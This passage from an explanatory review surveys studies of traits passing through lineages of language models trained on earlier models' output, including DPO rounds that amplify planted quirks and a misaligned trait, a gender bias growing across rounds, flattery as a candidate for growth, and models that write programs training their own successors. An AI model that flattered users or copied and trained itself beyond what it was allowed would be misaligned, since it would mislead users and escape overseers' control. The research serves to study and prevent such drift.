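Here $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The model now gives an answer probability $p$, and at the start of the round it gave that answer probability $p_0$. The constant $\kappa$ controls how strongly training discourages large departures from the starting model, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

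Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always preferred the newer model. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, faith in luck and bliss grew in most settings, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original weights, they grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped growing after the second round.

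Imitation has a fixed target, so a student that matches its teacher has nothing more to learn from it. The DPO loss, however, keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so each round can strengthen the trait further. Suppose each round adds 10 points to a trait. After five rounds, a lineage that trains the previous round's model each time has gained 50 points, while one that restarts from the original model each time has gained only 10.

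The continued models also received far more training in total, all of it in much the same direction. One long round might have strengthened the trait as much as several short ones. The result is therefore good evidence that repeatedly training the same weights strengthens a trait, but weaker evidence about inheritance between separate models. It also depends on the assumption that users never tire of the trait, and the datasets were tiny compared with those of a commercial lab.

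### Amplified into nonsense

Most of the models whose traits grew became worse at writing. In the supervised runs, the judge gave one model close to the maximum score for faith in luck, but its answers had turned into long strings of lucky emojis. A misaligned model trained on documents produced short, repetitive insults.

Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since a developer would be unlikely to release such a model or train another on its output. The deterrent is weaker for preference training, because those models usually kept high coherence scores while their traits grew. The clearest sign of damage was that their sentences became very short, which a company could miss if it checked only whether the answers made sense.

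### A bias that grew despite restarts

Roe and colleagues planted traits that the original models rarely showed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied their model's existing bias toward associating certain jobs with men or women.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had written. In the "seeded" method, the model continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens. In the "few-shot" method, it wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones. For the test, the model read a real biography from outside the training set and chose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gap in the table measures how much the model's accuracy within each profession differs between men and women.

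| Round | Continued, seeded | Continued, few-shot | Restarted, seeded | Restarted, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real biographies) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in all four lineages at first, and in three of them it was still well above its starting value at the end. In the continued seeded lineage, nurse shifted further towards women and professor further towards men. The fourth, the few-shot continued lineage, is not a real exception, because by round five its score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model that has lost that much ability may have lost some of its stereotypes too.

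Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before other damage appears. The first-round results support this, since the gap widened while the knowledge score hardly changed in the seeded lineages. Their other evidence, that the models became better at predicting text, is weaker because they measured it on each round's own training data, and model-written text may be easier to predict. The gap also jumps by three or four points between neighbouring rounds, which makes it an unreliable basis for ranking the lineages. A separate measure of gender bias, SoFA, does suggest that carrying the weights forward makes bias worse. It rose from 0.51 to 1.02 in the continued seeded lineage and to 0.66 in the restarted one.

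The simplest account, that traits build up only when weights carry over between generations, does not easily explain growth in restarted lineages. Iterated learning may explain why the two studies differ. A trait that the base model disfavours should fade, as planted bliss or misalignment often did. According to Ren and colleagues, a bias that the base model already has can grow well beyond its initial strength. But the studies also differ in their models, data and measures, and nobody has yet tested a planted trait and an existing bias in the same lineages.

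### Programs that train their own successors

None of these experiments tests whether models can build new improvements on earlier ones. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) comes closer, but it uses models far smaller than any chatbot.

Hintze's models can pass on copying errors that do no harm. Each model learns to write out a computer program that, when run, trains a new model on the program's own text. The new model then writes out the program in turn, and any mistake it makes is a mutation. In the simplest version, about 14 of every 20 copies were exact, and every mistake in the others broke the program. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the program. In one comment, "ever" became "evs.", and the misspelling passed to all 20 of that model's offspring and to all 20 offspring of one of those.

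For the next experiment, Hintze built a deliberately poor copier that made exact copies only 5.5% of the time. A hundred such models competed, each dividing a fixed computing budget between its own training and producing offspring. After 16 generations, the surviving models made exact copies 92% of the time. Nearly all of this improvement came from two successive mutations, a very small-scale example of one improvement building on another. In the ancestor, 2 of 24 offspring were exact copies. After the first mutation, which enlarged the network, 12 of 21 were exact. A descendant then acquired a mutation that raised the learning rate, and 21 of 25 were exact.

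Another lineage carried a 64-letter table of instructions for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Its play began no better than chance and was perfect by step 107, because Hintze favoured the offspring with the best tables at each step. This improvement is cumulative in Mesoudi and Thornton's basic sense, but the task, like the pigeons' route, has a best possible solution, beyond which the table cannot improve. An ordinary search program without a language model improved the table about as fast, so the models contributed little beyond copying and variation.

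Traits decayed when Hintze did not select for them. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the questions.

Perfect copying also stops progress. In a further experiment, the programs copied the models' weights directly and added small random changes. The same typing error arose in twelve populations and turned the instruction for making changes into a comment, so their models copied themselves perfectly from then on and could not improve. Populations that kept changing did little better. They handled 57–60% of the blocks correctly on average, compared with 50% at the start, and many died out as harmful changes accumulated.

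Hintze also tried the method with a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B. A new model trained on about two billion tokens of its parent's output learned to copy the program almost perfectly, but on general benchmarks it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. More training would have helped, but Hintze's projections suggest that the new model would still fall short of its parent after 100 billion tokens.

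### How little selection it takes

A trait that fades under plain copying can grow if people choose the data even slightly in its favour. Suppose a share $x$ of a model's answers show the trait, and raters are $w$ times as likely to keep an answer that shows it. If the next model retains a fraction $r$ of the trait's share in its training data, then

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{r\,w\,x_t}{1 - x_t + w\,x_t} \qquad\qquad x_\infty = \frac{rw - 1}{w - 1}$$

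A rare trait grows whenever $rw$ is greater than 1. At a retention of 0.9, roughly that of the later owl generations, a trait that raters favour by 10% still dies out. It settles at 40% of answers if they favour it by 20%, and at 70% if they favour it by 50%. Real training may not respond to the data so smoothly, but a preference too weak for any single rater to notice could determine whether a trait dies out or persists.

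This fits OpenAI's account of the goblins and the lineages Guo and colleagues studied, where only filtering for quality kept compositionality high. Roe and colleagues think flattery is an obvious candidate for such growth, since users tend to like agreeable answers. They suggest that developers limit the number of rounds of preference training on the same weights.

Selection can produce a stronger quirk or a better skill, depending on what the score measures. In one of Hintze's populations, models reproduced according to how few resources they used in training. In one generation, a mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

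### Testing the biological comparisons

The epigenetic comparison fits restarted lineages fairly well. If each generation clears most of what the last one acquired, traits should hold steady or fade and seldom build up, and the traits that Roe and colleagues planted mostly behaved that way. The comparison does not explain why a gender bias grew in models that restarted every round. It is even less useful for preference training that continues from the previous round's weights, since a mammal cannot pass its whole adult state to its young.

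Theories of culture explain more of the results. Henrich's model implies that difficult skills are lost when people copy without selection, and that choosing the best of many can reverse the loss. Hintze saw broadly the same pattern. Learners' attraction towards what they already favour could explain the growing bias. But neither theory would have predicted that two extra examples could turn growth into decay. Sampling error, which requires no biology, explains that better.

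Henrich's equation also makes a prediction that developers could check: each tenfold increase in the number of candidates should raise the best one's score by the same amount, 2.3 times $\beta$. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve instead of a Gumbel distribution, the gains shrink with each tenfold increase. Going from 10 candidates to 100 then adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports the same doubt about Henrich's result for human populations. The distribution can't easily be measured in those populations, but a developer could measure it for a model by scoring a few thousand of its answers.
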